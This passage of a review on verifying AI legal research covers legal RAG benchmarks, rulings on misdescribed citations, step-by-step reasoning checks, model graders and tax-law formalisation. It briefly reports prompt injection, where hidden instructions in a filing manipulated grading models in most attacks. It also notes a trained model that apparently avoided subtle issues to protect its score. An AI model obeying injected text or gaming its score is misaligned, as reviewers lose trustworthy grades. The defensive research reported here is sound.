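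In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the AI tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for surveying the law of all fifty states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and checked the answers against tables compiled by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw AI found 91% of the laws in the tables, but only half of its "yes" answers were right. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws, and 69% of its "yes" answers were right.

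One of the questions was whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from a person's unemployment benefits. Westlaw AI wrongly answered yes for 20 states. For Alaska, it cited provisions on recovering food stamp debts and on child support, none of which allow the deduction. For other states, it relied on laws about recovering overpaid unemployment benefits. All of these provisions concern debts and benefits, so a reader who only skims them could easily mistake them for support, as the tool did.

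The overall scores are probably too low, because the government's tables were incomplete. The researchers also tested STARA, a research system that some of them had helped to develop, and it initially scored 83%. When they checked its 181 apparent false positives by hand, they found that 135 were real laws the government lawyers had missed, which raised the score to 92%. They did not make the same full correction for the commercial tools, but they did check Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives on three questions and found that only 5 were correct. Westlaw AI also accepted at most 300 characters per query, so it received much less context than the others.

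Whether errors are counted per claim or per answer matters as much as the choice of tool. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) split the answers of eight experimental retrieval systems into separate claims and checked each one against the evidence. The best system combined a keyword search with GPT-5, by now an old model. On questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted. But its answers contained about 18 claims on average, and 20% of the answers had at least one bad claim. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 1.5% figure, even though the 20% figure is more relevant to users who rely on whole answers.

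Das and colleagues also tried to separate contradicted claims from merely unsupported ones. But for questions on a national civil code, they report contradicted claims in 16.6% of the same system's answers and claims of either kind in only 8.3%. The second figure should be at least as large as the first, so these numbers can't show how much of the problem comes from claims that are merely unsupported.

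The most recent results come from a much harder test, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It gave 13 models 413 questions written by practising lawyers, along with web search and access to CourtListener. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion the lawyers had set and its sources passed a check. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct, although it earned 85.4% of the available marks. Without search tools, only 8.7% of its answers were fully correct.

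In 4.3% of all attempts, the answer met every criterion but failed the source check because a link was invalid or did not lead to the cited authority. Far more answers failed because they left out a required point. The source check does not test whether the document supports each sentence that cites it, so the 4.3% does not measure how often citations fail to support their claims.

By 5 November 2026, the best score on the public leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) had risen to 55.77%, set by Gemini 4 Carbon. Three other models had 55.29%. These percentages match 116 and 115 correct answers out of 208 test questions, so first place led by a single question. A lawyer who relied on the best models for these questions without checking would still file an incomplete or wrong answer more than four times in ten.

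*Commit or Abstain?* mentions an October 2026 federal case in which the author of several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### How courts treat real cases cited for false claims

Courts find it easier to punish an invented case than a misdescribed one. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a federal case in New York, the lawyer Tricia Lindsay filed two briefs that cited nonexistent decisions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reprints much of the ruling. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein called a citation fabricated only if he could not find the case by name, or if it was not at the given reference and had nothing to do with the claim. He did not count typing errors or wrong case names as fabrications.

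He also did not count citations to real cases on the right topic whose holdings Lindsay had "completely mischaracterized", although he called such citations "grossly misleading and perhaps deserving of sanctions". He fined her $2,500 for the fabricated citations.

The distinction is practical because lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a real case decided, while nobody can defend a case that does not exist. But it also means that court records, and the databases that draw on them, understate the number of unsupported citations. According to UNC Law Library, LexisNexis plans for its warnings on rulings about AI errors to distinguish a fictional holding attributed to a real case from an invented case or quotation.

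*Leiske v. Kidd* deals with misdescribed cases. In January 2026, a senior partner at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief he had drafted and condensed with an AI tool. Five days later, the other side pointed out false citations, quotations and legal propositions. The partner filed a corrected brief the next day, in which he removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. When the other side objected again, he wrote that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

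The judge was Vice Chancellor Lori Will, who had also handled *An v. Archblock*. In her July order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026) gave an example of a problem that remained in the corrected brief. The brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries, people who must act in another's interest, almost always have a financial stake aligned with the organisations they serve. *Perconti* also involves fiduciaries, companies and money, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

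When Will ruled on the penalty on 13 November 2026, she rejected the argument that it was enough for the cases to be real and for the propositions to fit general principles of law, according to The Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026). The models in the traffic case made the error that this argument defends. Will held that a lawyer who learns of AI errors must go back to the authorities and correct the description as well as the quotation marks. The partner had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, but she held that he could not delegate the duty. *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (Krebs, 2026) also reports the $2,500 fine, which the partner had to pay personally.

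A reviewer can apply the same standard before filing by asking the drafter to put the supporting passage next to each claim, with its page and the name of the judge who wrote it. If the drafter can't find such a passage, they have to find an authority that does support the claim or drop the claim, because softer wording will not fix the citation.

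## Checking each step of the reasoning

Even when every cited authority exists and supports its claim, the reviewer must check whether the conclusion follows from the claims. The usual method is to split the argument into premises, which state law or facts, and inferences, which draw new conclusions from earlier steps.

### Splitting an argument

Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, describe a Korean lawsuit over an insurance payment after a death. The insurer won. Its case can be written roughly like this:

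1. The insurer has to pay only if the death resulted from an accident that was sudden, fortuitous and external.
2. An accident is external only if an outside event, such as choking, caused the death, and not an existing medical condition.
3. The deceased had fainted after drinking several times before.
4. An existing condition therefore caused the death.
5. The accident was therefore not external.
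6. The insurer therefore does not have to pay.

The reviewer checks steps 1 and 2 against the law and the contract, and step 3 against the evidence. For each later step, the reviewer assumes the earlier ones are true and asks whether the new one follows. Steps 5 and 6 follow by logic alone, but step 4 does not, because a person who has fainted before can still choke. The reviewer therefore has to weigh step 4 against the rest of the evidence.

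A reviewer who assumes the earlier steps are correct when checking a later one avoids counting the same mistake several times. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, describes the same rule in German examination law, under which examiners may not penalise a student again for a step that is wrong only because an earlier one was.

In the insurance case, OpenAI's o3 made what Lee and colleagues call a deduction error. It relied on a paramedic's report and wrongly concluded that the deceased had choked. EXAONE 3.5, a small model from the Korean company LG, made what they call a decomposition error. It never listed the three conditions for an insured accident, so it analysed the wrong questions.

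### Lucky conclusions and harmless mistakes

A model can reach the right conclusion through wrong steps. *LawThinker* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Chinese law. A man who had paid child support learned that he was not the father and asked whether he could reclaim the money. A model answered yes and cited Article 985 of the Civil Code, apparently because the words "unjust enrichment" matched. The answer is right, but according to the paper Article 985 does not apply and the correct basis is Article 122. An opponent could attack the argument, and the same misreading could produce a wrong answer on other facts.

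Some wrong steps do no harm. If the insurer had also misstated the date of the paramedic's report, its conclusion would stand, because nothing depends on the date. To test whether a wrong step matters, the reviewer can delete it and ask whether the remaining true steps still establish the conclusion. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, use this test to sort arguments into six classes:

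| Final answer | All steps true? | Do the true steps prove the right answer? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | Yes | Sound argument |
| Right | No | Yes | Harmless wrong step |
| Right | Yes | No | Gap in the argument |
| Right | No | No | Possibly right by luck |
| Wrong | Yes | Not considered | Probably a missing step |
| Wrong | No | Not considered | A wrong step may have misled the model |

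### How often each error occurs

The civil procedure study by Mishra and colleagues has the most detailed published counts of such errors in legal answers. Five models each answered 175 questions, producing 875 answers with 4,844 steps (3,969 premises and 875 conclusions). The researchers sorted faulty premises into three categories. In a misinterpretation, the model misreads, misapplies or leaves out part of the law or the question. In a factual hallucination, it contradicts the facts of the case or invents new ones. An irrelevant premise is one the answer does not need, even if it is true.

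Four students with access to the expert solutions graded 120 of the answers by hand, 30 from each of four models. The published counts add up to slightly less than these totals.

| What the graders found | Number |
|---|---|
| **Premises (537)** | |
| No error | 405 |
| Misinterpretation | 115 |
| Factual hallucination | 8 |
| Irrelevant premise | 8 |
| **Conclusions (120)** | |
| Right, with flawless reasoning | 35 |
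| Right, from a false premise | 9 |
| Right, from incomplete premises | 1 |
| Right option, but with its content altered | 3 |
| Wrong, from a false premise | 59 |
| Wrong, from incomplete premises | 11 |

Misinterpretations made up 88% of the premise errors. These are hard to catch in a quick review because the reviewer has to know what the rule means, whereas anyone can catch an invented fact by rereading the case file.

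Grading one answer took a person 30 to 60 minutes, so the researchers had GPT-4o grade all 875. At first they asked it to use the same category labels as the human graders. It often confused misinterpretations with the other two categories, and it missed many hallucinations. They then wrote a separate prompt for each kind of error. For hallucinations, GPT-4o wrote questions about the premise in one call and answered them from the case materials in another. A final call merged the findings into one explanation, which the researchers compared with the human one.

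The improved grader found 87% of the faulty premises, but it also flagged 44 of the 405 good ones, so about 28% of its warnings were false alarms. These add up over a whole answer, because a single false alarm rules out a perfect score. In the hand-graded sample, people found faulty reasoning behind 13 of the 48 correct conclusions, or 27%. GPT-4o's grades for the same four models on all 175 questions imply a rate of 54%. The larger set may have contained harder questions, but false alarms probably explain part of the difference. The study's finding that models often reach correct answers through faulty reasoning holds up, but the rate it reports is doubtful.

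Some disagreements are about the law itself. One answer described the intentions of Marla, the student in Denver, as "somewhat ambiguous", and GPT-4o marked this as a misinterpretation of the domicile test. But Mishra and colleagues also call her plans ambiguous when they explain the right answer.

Results depend heavily on the grading model. With the same prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash found 78% of the errors in one model's answers but accepted only 21% of the good premises. At those rates, about seven in ten of its warnings would be false alarms. Both graders are old models now, but a vendor who advertises only the share of errors found could still be selling a checker like this one.

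### Keeping the lowest score

A checker can also correct an argument while the model is still writing it. In *LegalReasoner*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built such a system to predict rulings by Hong Kong courts. They started from 185,495 cases and used GPT-4 to extract the claim, facts, disputed points, reasoning and ruling from each. After filtering, 58,130 cases remained.

One model identifies the disputed points and reasons about them step by step. A second model, the verifier, scores each step from 0 to 1 in three respects:

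- Correctness: does the step fit the facts and legal logic?
- Progress: does it move the argument towards a ruling?
- Potential: how likely is an argument that continues from here to reach the right ruling?

To produce training data for the verifier, GPT-4 judged correctness and progress by comparing each step with the court's reasoning. For potential, the system completed the argument many times from the same point and calculated

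potential = completions that reach the court's decision ÷ all completions.

In a new case nobody knows the court's decision yet, so the verifier has to estimate the scores from what it learned in training.

The final score of a step is the lowest of its scores for correctness, progress and potential, and the system flags any step below 0.5. Suppose a step gets 0.9 for correctness and 0.8 for progress, but only 3 of 10 completions reach the right ruling, so its potential is 0.3. The system would flag this step, whereas averaging would give it a passing 0.67 and let two good scores hide a serious fault. The claim that an employee's home is "a place of business" could get scores like these, because it is defensible and advances the argument but leads towards a deduction that the IRS refuses.

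After flagging a step, the system assigns it to one of eight error types and applies a correction for that type. If the step misapplies a legal principle, the system retrieves the statute and rechecks each requirement. If the step conflicts with the facts, the system traces the claim back to the evidence. If the amount of compensation is wrong, the system recalculates it with a short program.

The full system correctly predicted whether the court would accept or reject the claim in 80.3% of cases. Accuracy was 74.5% without verification and correction, and 72.4% for a Llama 3.1 70B model trained on the same cases without the step-by-step method. When the researchers replaced the trained verifier with an ordinary prompted model, accuracy fell only to 78.1%, so most of the benefit came from having some check and correction rather than from the verifier's training. Repairing faulty steps also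 worked better than writing ten complete answers and having a verifier choose the best, which reached 76.8%.

The evidence about the verifier itself is weaker. The verifier agreed with human labels on 85.7% of 160 steps, against 83.5% for GPT-4, a difference of three or four steps. The steps also came from the training data, and GPT-4 had access to the court's reasoning and ruling when it expanded the case facts. The researchers and legal experts screened out descriptions that gave away the result, but a lawyer with a new case has no court reasoning or ruling to help decide which facts matter.

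### Checking after every search

A verifier that only reads the argument may miss a misquoted statute. LawThinker, the system by Yang and colleagues, therefore combines database lookups with separate judgements by a language model. Whenever the main model searches for law, the control software automatically runs a check before the reasoning continues.

The verifier can look up the full text of a cited article in a database of 55,347 Chinese provisions. It can then use a separate prompt to check whether the provision fits the facts and, in criminal cases, whether the charge matches the law. Other tools check the order of a court procedure or the format of a document. The main model reads the results and decides whether to continue, revise the step or search again. It can store confirmed law in a memory for later.

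For the child support question, a lookup would show what Article 985 says, but only a judgement about relevance could rule the article out. The same underlying model that wrote the argument makes that judgement. The new prompt removes the assumptions made earlier in the conversation, but it does not add legal knowledge that the model lacks.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 508 simulated legal situations, with Qwen3-32B as the underlying model. The most informative comparison is with Search-o1, which gave the same model the same search tools but did not enforce any checks.

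| Measure (out of 100) | Search-o1 | LawThinker |
|---|---|---|
| Format of complaints | 53.3 | 87.7 |
| Following civil court procedure | 40.6 | 50.3 |
| Law cited in civil judgments | 21.2 | 23.2 |
| Law cited in criminal judgments | 39.5 | 40.4 |

The system greatly improved form and procedure but hardly improved the choice of law, which is the error its own example warns about.

### Grading order and completeness

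*LexReward* (Cai, Dai et al., September 2026) presents a way to grade the chain of reasoning as a whole, mainly to produce a training signal for Chinese legal models. The method scores whether the steps are in a logical order, whether any required step is missing, whether each step is correct, and whether any steps repeat or contradict one another. When a task prescribes the steps, as in an analysis of a tort claim, a program compares the answer with those steps. Otherwise, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, grades the answer.

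Under these scoring rules, a step is "correct" if it serves an appropriate function in the argument, so a step that states the wrong law in the right place could still pass.

To test the scores, the researchers took five models' answers to questions on Chinese tort cases and picked the highest-scoring answer to each question. A separate benchmark was used to grade the picks. The average answer earned 45.4 points out of 100, and those picked using the rules earned 47.8. Answers picked using a reward model, which learns to score answers from examples, earned 50.5 when the model was trained on these rules. A general-purpose reward model with no legal training reached 50.2, so the legal rules added little here. Completeness was the most useful criterion on its own.

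The researchers also used the scores to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Rewarding only the right outcome gives the same credit to a ruling reached by sound steps and one reached by luck. Training on outcomes gave 55.3 points, and training on the reasoning scores gave 56.4. This supports rewarding steps, but the gain is only about one point. The model trained on reasoning scores got 39.6 for identifying the right statutes, down from 42.1 before training.

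### Translating the steps into logic

An automated theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, can check an inference without relying on a language model's output to decide whether it is valid. Zheng and colleagues first use GPT-4o to translate the premises, steps and conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some". The prover then tries to derive each step and its opposite from the premises. A step is labeled true if the prover derives it, false if it derives the opposite, and unknown if it derives neither. For example, if only residents are eligible for a benefit and Ann is a resident, the claim that Ann is eligible is labeled unknown.

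Next, the software collects the true steps that add something new and uses the prover to check whether they are enough to establish the right answer. This distinguishes harmless mistakes from conclusions that were right by luck.

The researchers tested the method on 10,830 answers to logic problems, none of them legal. On FOLIO, the set closest to everyday language, it scored 84% for labelling steps (on a measure that combines precision and recall), compared with 45% when GPT-4o did the grading. But that score covers only problems that the prover could run, and about 32% of the FOLIO answers failed somewhere in the process, mostly in translation.

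Small errors in translating sentences into logic were enough to make proofs fail. "Either a plant or an animal" became a formula that also allowed both. A sentence about a song by a boy band lost the fact that the group was a boy band. The phrase "referee observer" got two different names, so the prover could not connect the sentences that used it. Giving one name to two different meanings would be a worse mistake in law. If the translation does this with "home", the prover will accept the invalid commuting argument as valid.

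The software also repeated a translation whenever the prover's result contradicted the known answer to the problem. A reviewer of a legal filing has no answer key, so many bad translations would go unnoticed.

*Know Your Limits* (2026) compares several ways of using logic on legal text. Language models that reasoned in a formal notation were the most accurate, but they misread formulas, added assumptions that nobody had stated, and sometimes gave a plausible answer without running the solver. The solver confirmed only what followed strictly from the written assumptions, and legal texts leave many assumptions unwritten. A reviewer who receives a "formally verified" argument should ask for the solver's output and the list of assumptions.

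Mechanical tests can catch some bad translations. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) used numerical tests on mathematical theorems and checked for theorems that are only trivially true. These checks found translation errors that every grading model had missed, but they work only for statements that a computer can evaluate or for complete proofs, which excludes most legal claims.

### Grading against an expert's rubric

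An expert can write a rubric listing what a good answer to a particular question must contain. The model then only checks the answer against the rubric, rather than judging whether the argument is good. Lee and colleagues generated rubrics from 24,406 Korean judgments by extracting each issue and the court's conclusion on it. Two groups of lawyers who graded 44 answers this way agreed closely, at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The GPT and Gemini models agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74. Their main error was giving credit when an answer mentioned a similar but legally different concept.

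Nagl's review finds that material written for the specific question improves grading models' agreement with human graders more than anything else. Giving GPT-5 the sample solution and grading scheme raised its agreement with the human grade from 0.58 to 0.91 on 16 German exam scripts in public law, and from 0.31 to 0.60 on 71 scripts in criminal law. However, the same materials lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so a setup that works on one model may not work on the next.

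Several benchmarks from 2026 report fairly good agreement between model graders and human experts. The models that grade Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* agreed with the majority of three lawyers slightly better than the lawyers agreed with one another, though a majority is easier to match than a single opinion. *PLawBench* (2026), a set of Chinese legal practice tasks, uses Gemini 3 Pro Preview as its grader, chosen after three models were compared with human experts. Each of its items took about three hours of expert time to build, according to Nagl, which is practical for a test that many people reuse but not for most single filings.

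A sample solution can also mislead the grader. *BenGER* (2026) scores German case solutions on ten criteria, including how well they apply the law to the facts. Nagl reports that its grading model disagreed with people most about presentation and results reached by a different route from the sample solution. A court may accept such a route, so a reviewer should read any argument that a grading model rejects only for departing from the sample solution.

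In a Polish study, a grading model received the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for an exam on public procurement appeals, yet it gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. A checklist that awards points for many small steps can hide one fatal mistake, just as an average can, so the expert should state in advance which errors defeat the whole argument.

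Text inside a filing can also manipulate the model grading it. In one study that Nagl cites, 56.9% of attacks that hid instructions in an answer succeeded against grading models that used rubrics. Anyone who uses a model to check an opponent's filing should remove hidden text first.

### Rules that no step mentions

A theorem prover works only from the premises it receives, so it would approve the argument about the employee with the proper home office even though the argument leaves out section 67. In the civil procedure study, GPT-4o, used as a grader, could not tell whether a correct conclusion rested on complete or incomplete premises. People found only one correct conclusion with incomplete premises among 120 answers, but each question came with the relevant law. A filer has to find the law first, so omissions are probably more common in real filings.

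A rubric catches an omission only if its author thought of the missing rule. Lee and colleagues could list the issues because a court had already decided each case. LexReward's completeness score can show that an answer skipped the question of damages, but not that it left out an unusual exception.

Training a model to reason correctly at each step can make it omit more issues. When Lee and colleagues trained a small model on their scores, its conclusions improved but it covered fewer of the issues. They suggest that it learned to avoid subtle issues because a mistake would lower its score more than an omission. Giving the model relevant statutes and cases improved both coverage and correctness. A reviewer should therefore search for contrary law separately, even when the written steps score well.

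### When the grader shares the writer's error

A grading model can approve a false step because it makes the same mistake as the model that wrote it. Nagl cites research in which grading models without a reference answer agreed with experts only on questions the models could answer themselves. Asking a model to correct its own work did not help in tests by Mishra and colleagues, where a self-correction prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 53.7% to 48.6% and that of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 63.3% to 61.5%. Newer models may correct themselves better. The study checked GPT-4o's grades only on other models' answers, so the results don't show how leniently it graded its own.

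Using several models helps with some errors. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, cites a study in which combining three graders raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single grader. But using several models does not help when they share a view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 bar exam answers. Where the grading regulation was silent, the examiners split between two coherent readings. Nagl reports that 22 of the models graded at or near the majority's reading and none reproduced the minority's.

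To reduce the risk, the reviewer can choose a grading model from a different developer, give it the full text of each authority, and have it answer the legal question before it sees the argument. If its answer differs from the argument's conclusion, a person should examine the step where the two lines of reasoning diverge. If it reaches the same answer, its approval is still weak evidence on any point that the supplied texts do not settle.

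## Recomputing the answer from formally written rules

A model that grades an argument can make the same mistake as the writer. When the disputed answer is an amount or a yes or no, the reviewer can instead write the rules and facts as a computer program, run it, and compare the result with the filer's answer. Translating the rules and facts into code or logic is called formalisation, and the software that derives the answer is called a solver.

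The solver works only from the formal translation of the statute, so fluent wording in the filer's argument cannot affect the result. But a person or a language model has to translate the statute correctly.

### A rule and its exception as a program

Section 7703 of the Internal Revenue Code determines who counts as married for tax purposes. Someone with a spouse at the end of the year normally does, but someone who is legally separated under a court decree does not. Without the section's other exceptions, the rule looks like this in readable logic:

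```
married_for_tax(Person, Year) IF
    has_spouse_at_end_of(Person, Year)
    AND NOT legally_separated(Person, Year)
```

The facts of the case are separate statements, for example that Alice and Bob married on 24 January 1993. To decide whether Alice counts as married in 2017, the solver looks for a rule with that conclusion and tries to prove its conditions. No fact records an end to the marriage or a separation, so both conditions hold and the answer is yes. If the reviewer adds a separation decree from 2016, the same program returns no, which shows that a solver can handle a defeasible rule.

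The example follows the conventions of Prolog, a logic programming language from the 1970s that many legal studies use. Prolog treats anything it cannot prove as false, whereas the theorem prover in the previous section would have labelled Alice's separation unknown. This makes exceptions easy to write but omissions hard to notice. If the translator overlooks the decree, the program reports that Alice is married and gives no warning.

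The solver guarantees that the answer follows from the rules and facts in the program, and anyone can rerun the program and trace how it reached the result. A language model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer, because the model may not have followed the steps it wrote down. However, the solver can't ensure that the program means the same as the statute.

### The SARA dataset

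*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduced SARA, the standard test of this approach. The dataset contains 376 invented cases and nine edited sections of the federal tax code, on matters such as tax rates, marriage, dependents and employment taxes. In 276 of the cases, the question is whether a claim about the law is true, and in the other 100 it is how much tax somebody owes.

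Holzenberger and colleagues removed highly specific provisions and references to law outside the nine sections, so the answers are not those of the real tax code. They also translated every section and case into Prolog by hand, and the program answered all the cases correctly. A model's wrong answer therefore comes from a misreading or an error of logic or arithmetic. The median tax bill in the 100 computations is about $17,400, but the largest exceeds $2.2 million, so a single mistake can be very expensive.

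*OpenExempt* (2026) points out that SARA is limited to a small, fixed set of cases because people had to write each one by hand.

### Direct answers and model-written programs

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) compares two methods on the 100 computations. In the direct method, the model reads the nine sections and the facts and calculates the tax itself. In the other, it uses the same text to write a Prolog program containing the relevant rules and facts, and a solver runs the program. If the program fails or takes longer than 10 seconds, the system gives no answer. An answer counts as right only if it is correct to the nearest dollar.

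| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3 | Program | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5 | Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 | Program | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Direct | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Program | 38 | 10 | 52 | $249.64 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
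| GPT-4.1 | Program | 39 | 31 | 30 | $228.89 |

Writing programs reduced the number of wrong answers for all four models, but only o3 also gave more right answers. The other three gave fewer wrong answers mainly because a broken program produces no answer, while a model calculating directly always produced one. Smaller models could hardly use the method. Llama 3.3 70B wrote one program that gave the right answer and 43 that gave a wrong one. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

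### What the errors cost

The break-even price is the lowest average fee at which a company could prepare these returns if it had to pay for its own mistakes. Suppose the taxpayer owes y and the system calculates ŷ. The cost of one return is:

- ŷ − y, if the system overstates the tax;
- 20% of (y − ŷ), if it understates the tax by more than $5,000 and by more than 10% of y;
- $270, if it refuses to answer;
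- nothing, in all other cases.

The break-even price is the average of these costs. The 20% is the statutory penalty for a substantial understatement of tax, and $270 is the IRS's estimate of what the average American spends on filing.

For example, a system might overstate the tax on one return by $400, which costs $400, and refuse to answer on a second, which costs $270. On a third, it might understate a $20,000 tax bill by $8,000. Because $8,000 is more than both $5,000 and 10% of the bill, the penalty is 20% of $8,000, or $1,600. The average cost per return is $2,270 ÷ 3, or about $757.

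o3's price was much lower with programs than with direct answers because its wrong answers were fewer and far less expensive. Its 44 wrong direct answers cost about $643,000 in total, or $14,600 each. With programs, its 15 wrong answers cost about $2,000 in total, or $136 each, and its ten refusals cost $2,700. The prices are uncertain because a few huge errors can dominate the average. The 90% confidence interval for o3's direct price extends about $2,600 either way.

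The formula is also lenient towards understatements, since understating a bill by $4,900 costs nothing, while overstating it by the same amount costs $4,900. Jurayj and colleagues note that the law can impose the same penalty for negligence, but they assume that using an AI system to prepare a return is not negligent in itself. In another respect the formula is stricter than actual enforcement, because it charges the penalty for every substantial understatement and the IRS would not find them all.

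### Statutes translated by experts

In a second experiment, the models received the experts' Prolog version of the statutes and only had to translate the facts. For each case, another model picked the five most similar of the other 99 cases, whose expert translations served as examples. Jurayj and colleagues also tested a stricter version, in which the system accepted an answer only if two separate attempts produced the same amount.

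| Model | One attempt: right / wrong / refused | Price | Two agreeing attempts: right / wrong / refused | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 / 9 / 5 | $15.78 | 84 / 6 / 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87 / 8 / 5 | $247.99 | 81 / 5 / 14 | $40.08 |
| o3 | 81 / 13 / 6 | $60.26 | 74 / 8 / 18 | $58.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 / 18 / 4 | $468.66 | 73 / 9 / 18 | $271.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 / 16 / 44 | $378.73 | 20 / 3 / 77 | $215.33 |

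When given statutes that experts had already translated into formal rules, GPT-4.1 got 87 cases right on one attempt, up from 39 when it had to translate the law itself. It also beat o3, which spends more computation on reasoning before it answers. Simpler models seem well suited to copying the pattern of a few good examples.

These results are hard to transfer to a tax office. Someone has to translate the statutes into code first and revise the code whenever Congress amends the law. The examples also came from the same small dataset as the test cases, whereas a real client's circumstances may not resemble any case an expert has already translated.

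### Agreement between two attempts

Requiring agreement reduced wrong answers for every model in the table but increased refusals. Whether this saved money depended on which wrong answers it removed. GPT-4.1's eight wrong answers cost about $23,400 in total, and the five that remained after the check cost $228. For GPT-5, the check removed three wrong answers, but the total cost of its errors stayed at $228, so the additional refusals nearly doubled the price. The paper's discussion attributes the $15.78 price to two agreeing attempts, but its results table lists that price for a single attempt.

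A filer who wants a correct return, not just a low expected penalty, would still have reason to prefer the check, because the return they sign could contain mistakes that cost nothing under the formula.

Two direct answers by o3 agreed in 58 cases, but 17 of those answers were wrong. Combining different methods worked better. When GPT-4.1's direct answer had to match the result of a program using the experts' statutes, the system made no errors, but it refused to answer in 53 of the 100 cases.

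### Changed rules and memorised cases

SARA has been public since 2020, so models may have seen its cases in training. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a multiple-choice quiz in which models had to pick a case's original wording from close paraphrases. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90%, GPT-5.2 at least 64% and GPT-4o about 25%. A model that recognises the wording has probably seen the case, though it may not have memorised the answer.

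The researchers then changed numbers in the statutes, in the facts, or in both, and made the same changes in the expert-written Prolog so that the solver could compute the new correct answers. The table gives average accuracy across the twelve models they tested. In the program method, the models translated only the facts.

| Question | Direct: original | Direct: rules and facts changed | Program: original | Program: rules and facts changed |
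|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this claim about an amount true? | 93% | 78% | 94% | 92% |
| How much tax does the person owe? | 58% | 50% | 83% | 80% |

Direct answers got clearly worse after the changes, while the accuracy of the programs stayed fairly stable. One exception was o4-mini, whose programs fell from 85% to 70% accuracy on the tax computations.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues attribute much of the drop in performance on direct answers to memorisation. This explanation is supported by the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which recognised few of the original cases and held up well on the yes-or-no questions. But the new false claims differed from the true amount by only 1% to 5%, so they may also have been harder to reject. Either way, a reviewer would do better to test a tax tool on invented figures than on a published benchmark.

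In 172 yes-or-no cases without arithmetic, about matters such as who counts as a dependent, all twelve models were more accurate when they answered directly than when they formalised the case, because translating the facts into exact code introduced more errors than the solver prevented.

### Programs for whole tax forms

Newer models can translate much more than nine edited sections. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn 26 American tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of code. Each calculated box on a form became a separate function. The software ran the functions on completed sample returns, compared every box with the expected value, and had the model rewrite any function that gave a wrong result. The final test used returns that accountants had written independently and that had not been used to correct the functions.

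GPT-6 with web search got 66% of the 2025 returns entirely right when it calculated them directly. Its program got 95% right before any repair and 100% afterwards. Judging by the percentages, the direct answers covered 50 returns and the programs only 40, so the comparison is approximate. GPT-6's program got all 51 of the 2024 returns right.

Translating the rules into a program did not by itself help every model. Claude Opus 5.5 got 64% of the 2025 returns right when it answered directly with web search, but only 52.5% with its first program. Repairing single functions raised this to 85%, and ordinary debugging of the whole program raised it to 95%. One bad function can also make most returns wrong, even if the rest of the program is good. GPT-5.5's repaired program for 2024 calculated 91% of the boxes correctly but only 35% of the returns, mainly because it got the refund line wrong.

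Even a perfect score leaves much of a program untested. The sample returns used for repairs exercised only 44% of the program's branches, which are the paths it takes depending on whether a condition holds. The final test exercised about 73%. Many exceptions are branches, so a program could pass every test and still get a rare exception wrong.

Han and colleagues therefore also used mathematical proof to compare 50 randomly chosen functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with the reference code. An AI agent proved that the two versions always give the same result for 43 of the functions, and it found inputs on which they differ for the other seven. In six of those seven, the error was Claude Opus 5.5's. In the seventh, it was in the reference code, which gave certain widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000. If the model had copied this error, the two versions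 would have agreed and the proof would not have revealed it.

Giving a model tools does not always improve its results. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) put the statute in a file that models could search and let them run calculations in Python. On hard SARA computations, GPT-5.2 improved from 30% to 60%, while the smaller Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%. Runs longer than ten minutes counted as wrong, which may explain part of the fall.

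### How translations go wrong

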